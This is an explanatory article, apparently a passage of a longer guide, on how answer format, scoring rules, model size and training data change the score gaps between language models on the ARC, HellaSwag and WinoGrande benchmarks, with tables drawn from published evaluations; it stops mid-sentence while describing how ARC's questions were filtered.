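# How Model Size and Benchmark Design Affect Measured Gaps on ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande

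## The three benchmarks and what a gap between two models is

ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande are three benchmarks, or tests, for language models, which are programs that learn to predict text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published them in 2018 and 2019. All three are multiple-choice, and a model's score is its accuracy, the percentage of questions it answers correctly. The gap between two models is the difference between their accuracies, in percentage points.

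The gap between the same two models often differs greatly from one of these benchmarks to another. Two models can be 60 points apart on ARC and 30 on WinoGrande, and in some pairs the model that scores higher on one benchmark scores lower on another. Differences in the models' size and training text explain part of this variation, and how the tests work explains much of the rest.

### What each benchmark asks

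The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), from *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018), is a collection of 7,787 science questions that examiners wrote for school tests, mostly American ones, for pupils of roughly 8 to 13. In one question, pupils choose which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it: luster (the correct answer), mass, weight or hardness. Nearly all the questions have four answer options, but a few have three or five, so random guessing scores 25.02% rather than exactly 25%.

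ARC's Challenge Set contains the 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched a large collection of web text for sentences matching an answer, and the other counted which words tend to occur together. The remaining 5,197 questions make up the Easy Set. Most comparisons of models use the 1,172 test questions of the Challenge Set, and "ARC" below means those unless the word "Easy" follows.

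ARC tests science knowledge at least as much as common sense, though reports on new models usually list it under common sense. One question asks why a bicycle goes faster on a smooth road, which a pupil can work out from everyday experience. But others require science lessons, such as which element makes up most of the air, or what color of flower results from crossing a red-flowered plant with a white-flowered one. A model trained on many textbooks therefore starts with an advantage. Clark and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 Challenge questions by the knowledge they require, and the types included definitions, basic facts, causal processes and the conduct of experiments. They acknowledged that the proportions depended on subjective judgment. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) objected that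 these types were not clearly defined, and asked ten annotators to use a fuller scheme. Neither group treats ARC as a test of common sense alone.

Clark and colleagues gave no human score for ARC. Readers who search for one are likely to find figures for a different ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), which consists of grid puzzles and does not test school science. *H-ARC* (2024), for instance, reports that people averaged 76.2% on that test's training puzzles and 64.2% on its evaluation puzzles.

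*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a description. It uses about 25,000 openings from video captions and 45,000 from the how-to site WikiHow, each with four possible endings. In one item, a bearded man talks to the camera and pulls faces. In the possible endings, he rolls down a towel and scrubs the floor, wipes somebody's face and leads into a man playing a flute, eats on a ladder while still talking, or holds up a razor and starts to shave. The caption's human writer wrote the last ending. A language model wrote the others, and a filtering procedure kept those that a second model had trouble telling from the real ones. Random guessing scores 25%. People scored 95.6%, while Google's BERT-Large, the best model at the time, scored 47.3% even after training on the task.

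WinoGrande has the shortest questions of the three benchmarks and only two answer choices for each. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) modeled it on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. A typical item says that Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them had less time to get ready for school, and the model has to fill in the name. Replacing "less" with "more" changes the answer from Robert to Samuel. Paid online workers wrote the sentences in such pairs, and an automatic filter then cut 43,972 problems to 12,282 by removing those that could be answered from patterns in the wording. The filter sometimes removed only one question of a pair, so about a third of the remaining questions have no partner. Guessing scores 50%, and people scored 94.0%.

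The answers to WinoGrande's test questions are not public, so researchers report scores on the 1,267 questions of the validation set, as *WinoWhat* (2025) explains. Developers normally use a validation set to check their work in progress.

| Benchmark | Answers per question | Chance level | Questions in all | Questions in the usual evaluation set | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 4 (a few have 3 or 5) | 25% | 2,590 | 1,172 | none in the original paper |
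| ARC Easy | 4 (a few have 3 or 5) | 25% | 5,197 | 2,376 | none in the original paper |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | about 70,000 | 10,042 | 95.6% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50% | 43,972 (12,282 after filtering) | 1,267 | 94.0% |

Both human scores are majority votes, with five workers per question for HellaSwag and three for WinoGrande. Voting usually corrects individual mistakes, so a model that scores 94% on WinoGrande matches the combined answers of three workers and probably scores higher than most of them would alone.

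### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. The "1B" in a name like Pythia-1B means about one billion of them. Training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of training tokens is a measure of how much the model has read. The two together determine the training compute, the total amount of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is

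compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six comes from counting operations. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

A smaller model can have had more training than a larger one. *Arkios* (2026), a report on a small English and Nepali model, lists 300 billion training tokens for the older Pythia-1.4B and 3 trillion for TinyLlama-1.1B. By the rule, that comes to 2.5 × 10²¹ operations for Pythia and 2.0 × 10²² for TinyLlama, about eight times as many. TinyLlama leads by four points on ARC Challenge (30 against 26) but trails by two on ARC Easy (55 against 57), so the two halves of ARC rank the models differently.

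"Size" has also become ambiguous, so comparisons by parameter count should specify which count they use. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on any given token. For these models, the rule uses the active parameters rather than the total. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one model with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and a larger one with 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active. Both trained on 32 to 33 trillion tokens, so the larger had roughly four times the compute. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes Logos, a model that stores 10.23 billion parameters and activates 1.18 billion on each pass. It passes every token through the same layers twice, so its effective count for the rule is 2.36 billion.

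The text-prediction stage produces a base model, which companies usually then tune to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A base model can only continue text, so evaluators have to present a test question as text to be continued. They often put solved examples before the question, and "25-shot" in a results table means they used twenty-five.

### The same two models, three different gaps

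*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard way of running benchmarks and reports scores on all three tests for 15 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Of these models, all now historical, the weakest on average was Pythia-1B, from the research group EleutherAI, and the strongest was Meta's Llama3-70B. Between these two, accuracy rises from 31.4% to 93.7% on ARC (a raw gap of 62.3 points), from 48.0% to 89.5% on HellaSwag (41.5 points) and from 52.7% to 84.1% on WinoGrande (31.4 points).

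The two models are twice as far apart on ARC as on WinoGrande. This pair can't show which benchmark responds most or least to model size, because the models also differ in training data. Different organizations trained them on different text and on very different amounts of it. The ARC scores also come from two answer formats. For Pythia-1B, each answer was scored separately, while Llama3-70B was given all the answers together and picked a letter. WinoGrande also has a chance level of 50%, which leaves less room above guessing than on the other tests.

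Other pairs from the same set of scores show how little a single pair can settle.

| Pair of models | ARC gap | HellaSwag gap | WinoGrande gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B to Llama3-70B | 62.3 | 41.5 | 31.4 |
| Pythia-1B to OLMo-1B | 7.2 | 17.2 | 6.6 |
| Llama3-8B to Llama3-70B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 to Llama2-13B | 0.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 |

Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B are about the same size, and both had their ARC answers scored separately. Their gap is by far the widest on HellaSwag, where it is more than twice the ARC gap. Within the Llama 3 family, the gap is again widest on ARC, though by much less than in the first row, and the HellaSwag and WinoGrande gaps are nearly equal. The last pair is almost tied on ARC but nearly four points apart on HellaSwag. The order of the columns changes from row to row, which would not happen if each benchmark had one fixed sensitivity to "better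 models".

### Who uses the tests in 2026

Developers of large open models still run all three benchmarks on base models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compares five of the largest open base models. Their scores range from 95.2 to 97.4 on ARC, from 88.9 to 90.9 on HellaSwag, and from 79.3 to 85.2 on WinoGrande. On ARC and HellaSwag the models are bunched near the top, which researchers call saturation. WinoGrande now separates the models the most, although it showed the smallest gap between Pythia-1B and Llama3-70B. NVIDIA's own model comes first on ARC but last on WinoGrande, 5.9 points behind GLM-4.5. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether that reflects a weakness in the model or a peculiarity of the test.

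*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) continues the practice, giving all three scores for two base models with 120 and 30 billion total parameters. The gaps are 2.8 points on ARC, 3.7 on HellaSwag and 1.0 on WinoGrande. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) notes that NVIDIA now presents all of ARC's answer options at once but has not changed the format of HellaSwag and WinoGrande. DeepSeek has dropped ARC from its base-model comparison and kept the other two. Its larger V4 model, with four times the compute, leads the smaller by only 2.3 points on HellaSwag and 2.0 on WinoGrande.

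Evaluations of finished products generally leave out these three benchmarks. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open models from Google DeepMind, evaluates the tuned versions on graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming and similar material, and uses none of the three. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) is an exception, applying ARC Challenge to chat models with and without step-by-step reasoning. But the test provides little information about strong models when their scores are near the maximum.

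The three benchmarks are still most useful for small models. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) uses all three on a model of 135 million parameters that trained on a single graphics card. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) screened a longer list of benchmarks at 150 million parameters and kept those whose scores varied by at least two points between training set-ups and roughly followed the models' skill at predicting text. HellaSwag, ARC Challenge and WinoGrande met both criteria, but ARC Easy did not. Two points is a low threshold, equal to 23 questions on ARC Challenge. Vollmer, working alone, compared two small models with 27 open base models under identical prompts, and also used HellaSwag to watch for problems during training. Partway through Logos's training to handle longer documents, its HellaSwag score had slipped from 75.2 to 74.3,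 suggesting that it had lost little of its ability on short text.

The remaining use is comparing training data. A team trains several small models that are identical except for their training text and sees which scores best. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) uses all three benchmarks to judge a method of selecting text. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on models for Portuguese, trained four models of 1.5 billion parameters on different mixtures and chose ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, among others, because they give a usable signal early in training. On HellaSwag, a mixture of educational and synthetic text reached 46.0%, against 38.3% for non-educational text. These models have the same number of parameters, yet the gap of 7.7 points equals the HellaSwag gap between Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B in the table above. The match is weak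 evidence, since the languages differ and a point near 40% need not mean the same as a point near 85%, but it is a reason for caution in reading a gap as a measure of size.

### The order of the steps

The complications are easiest to handle in a particular order. The answer format comes first, because changing it can move a score more than changing the model, and no later calculation can repair a comparison that mixes formats. The questions and their wrong answers, some of which are faulty, come second. The number of questions comes third, because it sets the smallest gap that can be distinguished from luck. Larger gaps then need a common scale before they are compared across benchmarks. The next step is to allow for models that were trained on the task or on the benchmark's questions. It makes sense to divide a gap between parameter count and training data, and to consider what it shows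 about a model's knowledge or common sense, only after these steps.

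## Choosing the answer format and the scoring rule

A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the evaluator's software has to turn those probabilities into a choice of answer. There are two common formats for this. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, in both. On ARC, the two models scored 6 points apart in one format and 35 points apart in the other.

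### One ARC question in both formats

One ARC question asks which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands together to warm them. The options are dry palms (the correct answer), wet palms, palms covered with oil and palms covered with lotion.

In the multiple-choice format, the prompt gives the question, then four options labeled A to D, then the word "Answer:". The evaluation software compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. It ignores all other tokens, even if the model gave one of them a higher probability.

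In the cloze format, the text contains only the question and the word "Answer:". The software adds each option separately, such as "dry palms", and records how probable its words are at that point. An option's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so "dry palms" gets the probability of "dry" after "Answer:" times the probability of "palms" after "dry". Because these products are tiny, the software uses their logarithms. A log-probability is 0 for a certainty and becomes more negative as the text becomes less likely.

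The cloze format goes back to GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. According to Gu and colleagues, its developers got much better results with this format than with lettered options. An option such as "none of the above" makes no sense in the cloze format, because the prompt doesn't list the other options. A rarer hybrid lists the options without letters and then scores the full text of each one.

### Four ways to score a cloze answer

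Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so a long answer is usually less probable than a short one, regardless of which is right. Evaluators correct for this in different ways. In the formulas below, *a* is the answer, *q* is the text with the question, and *u* is a neutral text without it, usually the word "Answer:".

| Rule | Score of answer *a* |
|---|---|
| No normalization | ln P(*a* given *q*) |
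| Per token | ln P(*a* given *q*) ÷ number of tokens in *a* |
| Per character | ln P(*a* given *q*) ÷ number of characters in *a* |
| Division by the probability without the question (PMI) | ln P(*a* given *q*) − ln P(*a* given *u*) |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer, so a phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common everywhere. Subtracting the logarithms is the same as dividing the probabilities.

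Suppose a model assigns these log-probabilities to George's options. The numbers are invented, each word counts as one token, and the character counts include the space before the answer.

| Answer | Tokens | Characters | With the question | Without the question | Per token | Per character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry palms | 2 | 10 | −9.0 | −14.0 | −4.50 | −0.90 | **5.0** |
| wet palms | 2 | 10 | **−8.4** | −12.6 | −4.20 | −0.84 | 4.2 |
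| palms covered with oil | 4 | 23 | −13.0 | −16.5 | **−3.25** | −0.57 | 3.5 |
| palms covered with lotion | 4 | 26 | −14.0 | −17.2 | −3.50 | **−0.54** | 3.2 |

The answer with the highest score is chosen, and here each rule chooses a different one (in bold). Without normalization, "wet palms" scores highest because it is short and more familiar than "dry palms". Per token, the longer phrases score higher because "with" is easy to predict after "covered", which raises their average. Per character, "lotion" beats "oil" only because it is a longer word. PMI chooses the right answer, "dry palms", an unusual phrase that the question makes much more likely.

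PMI does not always do so well on real tests. These are the average cloze scores of the 15 base models that Gu and colleagues tested:

| Rule | ARC | ARC Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 43.7 | 77.0 | 57.5 |
| Per token | 46.4 | 76.5 | 73.0 |
| Per character | 47.3 | 78.7 | 74.5 |
| PMI | 49.0 | 70.0 | 61.2 |

On ARC, PMI scores best on average, probably because many answers contain phrases that a model would rarely produce unprompted. But on ARC Easy, it scores almost nine points lower than the per-character rule. On HellaSwag, whose endings differ in length, dividing by length raises the score by about 16 points or more.

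The scoring rule affects the gaps between models as well as their scores. On HellaSwag, Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B are 17.2 points apart under the per-character rule (see the earlier table of model pairs), 11.7 with no normalization, and 8.8 under PMI. On ARC, they are 6.0 points apart under the per-character rule and 7.2 under PMI. The HellaSwag gap is therefore almost three times the ARC gap when both benchmarks use the per-character rule, but only about 1.2 times when both use PMI.

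In OLMES, Gu and colleagues prescribe PMI for ARC Challenge, the per-character rule for ARC Easy and HellaSwag, and no normalization for WinoGrande. They based these choices partly on which rule gave the highest accuracy. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, object that a rule can give high accuracy without giving a useful signal. They evaluated 26 models of 2 billion parameters, each trained on one of four European languages, and checked whether scores rose steadily during training, were clearly distinguishable from chance and ranked the models in a stable order. PMI won 66% of its comparisons with other rules on separating scores from chance, but only 18% on steady improvement. The per-character rule was narrowly the best overall. These results are a reason to doubt PMI as a default for small models, but they don't settle the question,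 because the tests did not include the English ARC or HellaSwag.

WinoGrande avoids this problem because the software scores the same words after each answer. In one item, John moves a couch out of the garage and into the backyard to make space, and the model has to decide which of the two is small. The software builds two texts, one ending in "The garage" and the other in "The backyard", and measures the probability of the continuation "is small." after each. Because the continuation is the same, dividing by its length or subtracting its probability without the story cannot change which text scores higher. The software never scores the words "garage" and "backyard" themselves, so the more common word has no advantage.

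EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running these tests, reports the score without normalization as "acc" and the per-character score as "acc_norm". Two results tables labeled "ARC, cloze" can therefore differ by several points for the same model if one uses acc and the other acc_norm.

### Weak models need cloze, strong models gain from options

Gu and colleagues tested their 15 models on each benchmark in both formats, with five solved examples before every question. On ARC, the eight weakest models scored between 24.1% and 28.1% in the multiple-choice format, close to guessing. In the cloze format, the same eight scored between 31.4% and 49.7%. They had evidently learned some science but could not use it to choose the right letter. Falcon-7B, for instance, scored 27.2% with lettered options and 49.7% without them.

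Strong models show the opposite pattern on ARC. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% when the prompt listed the answer options and 69.0% in the cloze format, which omits them. Its error rate was nearly five times as high in the cloze format, so the cloze score is a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the multiple-choice format at best roughly matched the cloze format. Llama3-70B scored 89.1% with multiple choice and 89.5% with cloze on HellaSwag, and 79.6% against 84.1% on WinoGrande. The shortfall was large for weaker models. Llama2-13B scored 62.4% with multiple choice on HellaSwag and 83.9% with cloze. This is probably because the cloze versions of both tests are ordinary text prediction, which the models were trained to do, while multiple choice adds the unrelated step of matching an answer to its letter.

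That pattern has exceptions among the top models. In a larger set of 40 models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did best with letters on both HellaSwag (97.5%) and WinoGrande (84.3%).

Models learn the multiple-choice format at some point in training, and the change can be fairly abrupt. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424, a 7-billion-parameter model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects. Early in training, its cloze score rose while its multiple-choice score stayed at chance. After about 400 billion training tokens, the multiple-choice score began to climb, and it finished well above the cloze score, which had levelled off. Someone who compared versions of this model from before and after that point, scoring only by answer letters, would see a large gap and might well take it for a gain in knowledge.

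Model size alone does not determine when a model can answer questions with lettered options. StableLM2-1.6B scored 50.6% on ARC in this format, while five models of about 7 billion parameters scored near chance. Newer models have usually been trained on more questions of this kind, which makes it harder to compare models from different generations.

The results of Lee and colleagues for 22 newer models, from 0.6 to 24 billion parameters, show the same division between the benchmarks. These are average scores with no solved examples:

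| Benchmark | Multiple-choice format | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 |

The low HellaSwag figure is partly due to the lack of examples in the prompt. When answering with letters, the base version of Mistral-Small-24B scored 25.2% with no examples, about what guessing would give, 74.6% with one solved example, and 82.0% with ten. Its cloze score changed by less than two points over the same range. The large gain from one example shows that the model's initial problem was the letter format rather than a lack of common sense.

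Examples don't always help. Llama-3.2-1B's score on ARC with letters fell from 44.3% to 32.5% as the number of examples rose from zero to ten.

Qian and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on which format to use when comparing small models. They paired evaluation set-ups that differed in a single choice and counted how often each option gave the better signal. Among the 2-billion-parameter models, cloze gave the better signal in 76% of its comparisons and the multiple-choice format in 20%. For three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. The result for small models has more evidence behind it, but the shift with size is only suggestive, because the study had just three larger models and several formats were available only for the Finnish and Norwegian tests.

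### What the format does to a gap

The format matters partly because it changes some models' scores more than others', as the two smaller Llama 2 models show. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC scores for these two models from several sources, including Meta's Llama 2 paper, a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and Meta's Llama 3 documentation.

| Source of the scores | Format | Solved examples | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Gap |
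|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 paper | cloze | 0 | 45.9 | 49.4 | 3.5 |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | cloze | 25 | 53.1 | 59.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 documentation | multiple-choice | 25 | 53.7 | 67.6 | 13.9 |

The last two rows would both be labeled "25-shot ARC Challenge" in a results table, yet one gap is more than twice the other. They differ because showing the options adds 8.2 points to the 13B model's score but only 0.6 to the 7B model's.

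The right gap depends on what the reader wants to know. For choosing a model to answer lettered questions, the 13.9-point gap is the relevant one. As a measure of how much science a model gains from nearly twice the parameters, that gap also includes the ability to compare listed options and name one. The 6.3-point gap excludes this ability, but it also misses knowledge that the 13B model can use only when it sees the alternatives.

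Comparing scores from different formats is worse than using either format throughout. On ARC-Challenge with 25 examples, Mistral-7B scores 60.0 on the Hugging Face leaderboard and Llama3-8B scores 78.6 in Meta's documentation, which suggests a gap of 18.6 points. On the leaderboard, Llama3-8B scores 60.2, a lead of 0.2 points.

The five-example scores from Gu and colleagues allow the same check on all three benchmarks:

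| Pair of models | ARC: cloze / letters | HellaSwag: cloze / letters | WinoGrande: cloze / letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B to Llama3-70B | 37.6 / 69.6 | 41.5 / 65.5 | 31.4 / 29.2 |
| Llama2-7B to Llama2-13B | 2.0 / 14.7 | 5.0 / 21.0 | 3.2 / 3.7 |
| Llama3-8B to Llama3-70B | 11.9 / 14.4 | 7.7 / 25.3 | 7.9 / 18.0 |

The earlier ARC gap of 62.3 points between Pythia-1B and Llama3-70B mixed the two formats. When cloze is used throughout, as in the first row, the ARC gap falls to 37.6 points, not much more than WinoGrande's, and HellaSwag's gap becomes the largest.

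Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B are an even starker case. With no examples and lettered options, Lee and colleagues found a gap of 35.2 points on ARC and less than 0.1 on HellaSwag, where both models scored at about chance level. In the cloze format, the gaps are 6.4 points on ARC and 15.8 on HellaSwag. ARC therefore appears more sensitive to model size than HellaSwag with lettered options, but less sensitive in the cloze format.

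The evaluation set-up can also change how models rank. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models, identical except for their training text, under two reasonable-looking set-ups. The two rankings were largely opposite, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of −0.6, where −1 would mean exactly reversed. The training text that ranked first in one set-up ranked last in the other. The set-ups differed in format, in normalization and in how the scores were combined, so the disagreement can't be attributed to format alone. But a team that used only one of them to choose its training data would not have known that the other gave a largely opposite ranking.

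### The case for showing the options

*In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) argues that evaluators should nearly always show the model the answer options on tests like ARC, because some questions hardly make sense without them. One question asks which item most likely has the greatest mass. "Puppy" is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but wrong if one of them is a horse. A model given only the question and the word "puppy" lacks the information to determine which case applies.

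Showing the model the answer options raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on ARC Challenge from 64% to 93%. Scores on ARC Easy rose much less, so the gap between the two sets shrank by up to a factor of six. This suggests that much of the Challenge Set's apparent difficulty for modern models came from the format.

Borchmann estimates that 31% of Challenge questions and 21% of Easy ones are hard to answer without seeing the other options. These figures are rough because OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the questions by following a list of examples, at least one of which contradicts itself. In that example, a question about molten rock is labelled unanswerable in isolation, but the explanation given is that one can easily check each option. Such questions also can't account for all of Llama 3.1 70B's 29-point improvement. If the model had guessed on that 31% in the cloze format and got every one right with the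 options in view, its score would have risen by only about 23 points. Seeing the options must also help with other questions, perhaps by showing what kind of answer the examiner wants.

Developers had already begun to switch formats, mostly without announcing it. Borchmann re-ran 12 published models in both formats to see which format reproduced each published score. Llama 2 70B's reported score of 57.4 matched its cloze result, while Llama 3 70B's reported 92.9 matched its result with options. The reported scores therefore showed an improvement of 35.5 points, but when both models were tested in the same format, the improvement was 6.8 points in cloze and 11.7 with options.

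The re-runs also changed the order of the models. Alibaba's Qwen 14B came last of the 12 in cloze, at 47.3%, 10 points behind Llama 2 70B. With options, it came fifth, at 86.6%, 7 points ahead of Llama 2 70B.

Showing the model the answer options also has practical advantages. People see the options when they take the test, so model scores can be compared with human scores. Each answer is a single-token letter, which avoids disputes over the scoring rule. Evaluators can also put the same question to commercial models that return only text. Borchmann concedes that the order of the options may affect the result and that a model may find patterns in them, but considers these drawbacks smaller than the benefits. He makes exceptions for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which are designed to test whether a model can identify a natural continuation.

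The argument is convincing for strong models on ARC. It fails for small ones, because a format in which eight models all score about 26% cannot rank them, however natural it is for people. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme example, Cloe, a model whose parameters can take only three values. Cloe scored 22.97% on MMLU, which looked like a complete failure until its developers found that it had answered "A" to 13,852 of 14,042 questions. They switched to length-normalized cloze scoring.

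Researchers who compare training data have the same reason to prefer cloze. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) uses it even for MMLU, which evaluators usually run with lettered options, because it is more reliable early in training. Others use the customary format for each test. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) uses lettered options for MMLU but scores the text of the answers on ARC and HellaSwag, so an average over these tests combines two kinds of measurement.

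### Taking the better of the two scores

OLMES deals with the conflict by running both formats and keeping the higher score. The score then reflects what weak models can do, and cloze does not lower the scores of strong ones. This is a sensible way to estimate how well a single model can perform, but it is less satisfactory for measuring the gap between models.

Reporting each model's better score causes difficulty when the weaker model does better in cloze format and the stronger one does better in multiple-choice format. The reported gap is then the stronger model's multiple-choice score minus the weaker model's cloze score. This gap is wider than if both models were scored in cloze format, because the stronger model's multiple-choice score is higher than its cloze score. It is narrower than if both were scored in multiple-choice format, because the weaker model's cloze score is higher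 than its multiple-choice score.

Llama 2 is in this position. With five examples, the 7B model scores 54.2 in cloze and 52.6 with letters, while the 13B model's better score is 67.3, with letters. OLMES uses each model's better score, so it reports a gap of 13.1 points. The gap is 2.0 points when both models are scored in cloze and 14.7 when both are scored with letters. The 7B model's two scores are so close that a slightly different set of questions could have made letters its better format. That would have changed the reported gap little, but readers who saw only the final scores still couldn't tell that the gap is 2.0 rather than 13.1 when both models are scored in cloze.

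Lee and colleagues go further and choose a format for each question, using a small model that predicts which will work better. On WinoGrande this raised accuracy by an average of 7 points over the better single format. The gain is hard to trust because the predictor's input includes the position of the right answer. A language model that always answers "A" would get every lettered question right if the predictor chose that format only when the answer was A. With this method, Qwen3-0.6B scored 81.2% on WinoGrande, higher than the 71.3% scored by the 8-billion-parameter base model from the same family, which is strange for a method meant to reveal ability.

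It is safer to report both models' scores in both formats, along with the gap in each. If the two gaps agree, readers can ignore the choice of format. If they differ, the difference indicates how much of the stronger model's lead depends on seeing the options.

### Knowing an answer and selecting it

Research since 2025 has begun to explain why a model can know an answer and still pick the wrong letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) finds that models answer lettered questions in two stages. The model first selects an option and only later, closer to the output, links it to a letter. Either stage can cause an error, but accuracy doesn't distinguish between selecting the wrong option and linking the right option to the wrong letter.

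*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) measures the loss with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from a model's internal activity. The probe often identified the right option when the model chose a wrong one. Because the probe was trained on correct answers, it may have learned part of the task itself, so its score is best treated as an upper estimate of the knowledge in the model. The losses were greatest on tests of reasoning, truthfulness and bias, and smaller on tests that depend mainly on knowledge. This suggests that the loss is limited on much of ARC, at least for models that can handle the format.

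*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) examined models that write out their reasoning before answering. In about 9% of its replies to multiple-choice questions, a Llama model did a valid calculation but then chose the wrong option.

*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) examines the reverse case, in which answer options help a model. It took questions that models had answered wrongly in their own words and asked them again with four options, in four different orders. A model passed a question if it chose correctly in at least three of the four orders. Llama-3.1-8B passed 60% of the questions it had missed, Qwen2.5-7B 54%, Gemma-2-9B 52% and Llama-3.2-1B only 6%. Random guessing would pass about 5%, so the smallest model gained almost nothing from seeing the options.

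Lettered options widen the ARC gap between small and large models partly because larger models often half-know an answer and can recognize it in a list. We can't tell from the result whether the 1B model lacked the knowledge or the skill of choosing among options, and a comparison of knowledge depends on that distinction.

The scoring software can hide such failures because it always returns one of the permitted answers. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 prompts, the most probable next token for Qwen3-4B was a letter, because the model had started to answer the quoted question. The five permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of about one in a thousand trillion, but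 the software still compared them and returned a meaningless forecast.

Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the permitted answers and treating a typical total below one half as a warning. It is only a warning, because in another of their tests comparing two very improbable answers still gave useful information. But on ARC the check takes no extra work, and a model that puts most of its probability on tokens other than A, B, C and D is probably not responding to the prompt as a multiple-choice question.

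### What to fix and report

A fair comparison uses the same format, the same scoring rule and the same solved examples for both models. The evidence above supports these starting points:

| Benchmark | Two small or early-stage models | Two strong models | Cloze scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | cloze | multiple-choice | PMI or per character |
| ARC Easy | cloze | multiple-choice | per character |
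| HellaSwag | cloze | cloze | per character |
| WinoGrande | cloze | cloze | none needed |

A comparison needs both formats if one model is small and the other strong, or if either scores within a few points of chance when answering with letters. It also needs both when testing the very strongest models on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, because some of them now do better with letters. When two small models are nearly tied on accuracy, it can help to compare the probability each assigns to the right answer, for instance in bits per byte.

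For ARC in cloze format, PMI usually gives higher scores, while scores from the per-character rule are easier to compare with older results. Either rule is acceptable if it is used for both models and named in the report.

The prompt needs a fixed wording too. Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation and the solved examples for five models on three tests, and the average over the variants never differed from the original score by more than 1.4 points. Larger changes matter more. On ARC, with five solved examples and per-token scoring, Gu and colleagues report 56.8% for Llama3-8B in the cloze format, while Lee and colleagues report 46.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the models answer with letters, their scores are less than a point apart. Lee and colleagues leave the words "Question:" and "Answer:" out of their cloze prompts, which is a likely cause of the larger gap in that format. Qian and colleagues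 found that several prompts per test gave a better signal than one, and that five solved examples did better than none.

A report should therefore state the format and scoring rule for each benchmark, the number of solved examples and how the evaluator chose them, the exact prompt, and the software version. It should also say whether the evaluator used every question, since OLMES samples only 1,000 of HellaSwag's 10,042. For multiple-choice scores, a count of how often the model chose each letter would have exposed Cloe's problem.

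Many published scores come without these details, so a reader may have to work out the format. The most reliable way is Borchmann's method of running one of the models in both formats and seeing which score matches. If the reader can't run a model, the score itself gives some indication on ARC. Across the 12 models that Borchmann re-ran, cloze scores ranged from 47% to 71%, and scores with lettered options ranged from 70% to 92%. A score of 85% almost certainly came from lettered options. A score of 55% could come from a large model in cloze or a small one in either format, and it should not be used in a comparison until someone has checked the format.

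## Checking the questions and the wrong answers

Researchers made ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande hard by trying them on the programs of the day and keeping what those programs got wrong, a method known as adversarial filtering. A test built this way is hard for the programs used for filtering, but not necessarily for a model released five years later. Filtering can also leave patterns in the distractors, the wrong answers offered beside the right one, that help a model rule them out. If one model benefits from those patterns more than another, the gap between their scores changes.

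### The exam questions that two programs failed

To sort ARC's exam questions, Clark and colleagues used two programs and about 50 billion tokens of web text. The search program joined the question to each answer in turn, used the result as a search query, and chose the answer whose best-matching sentence scored highest. The other program measured how strongly phrases in the question and phrases in each answer go together. For two phrases *x* and *y*, the measure is

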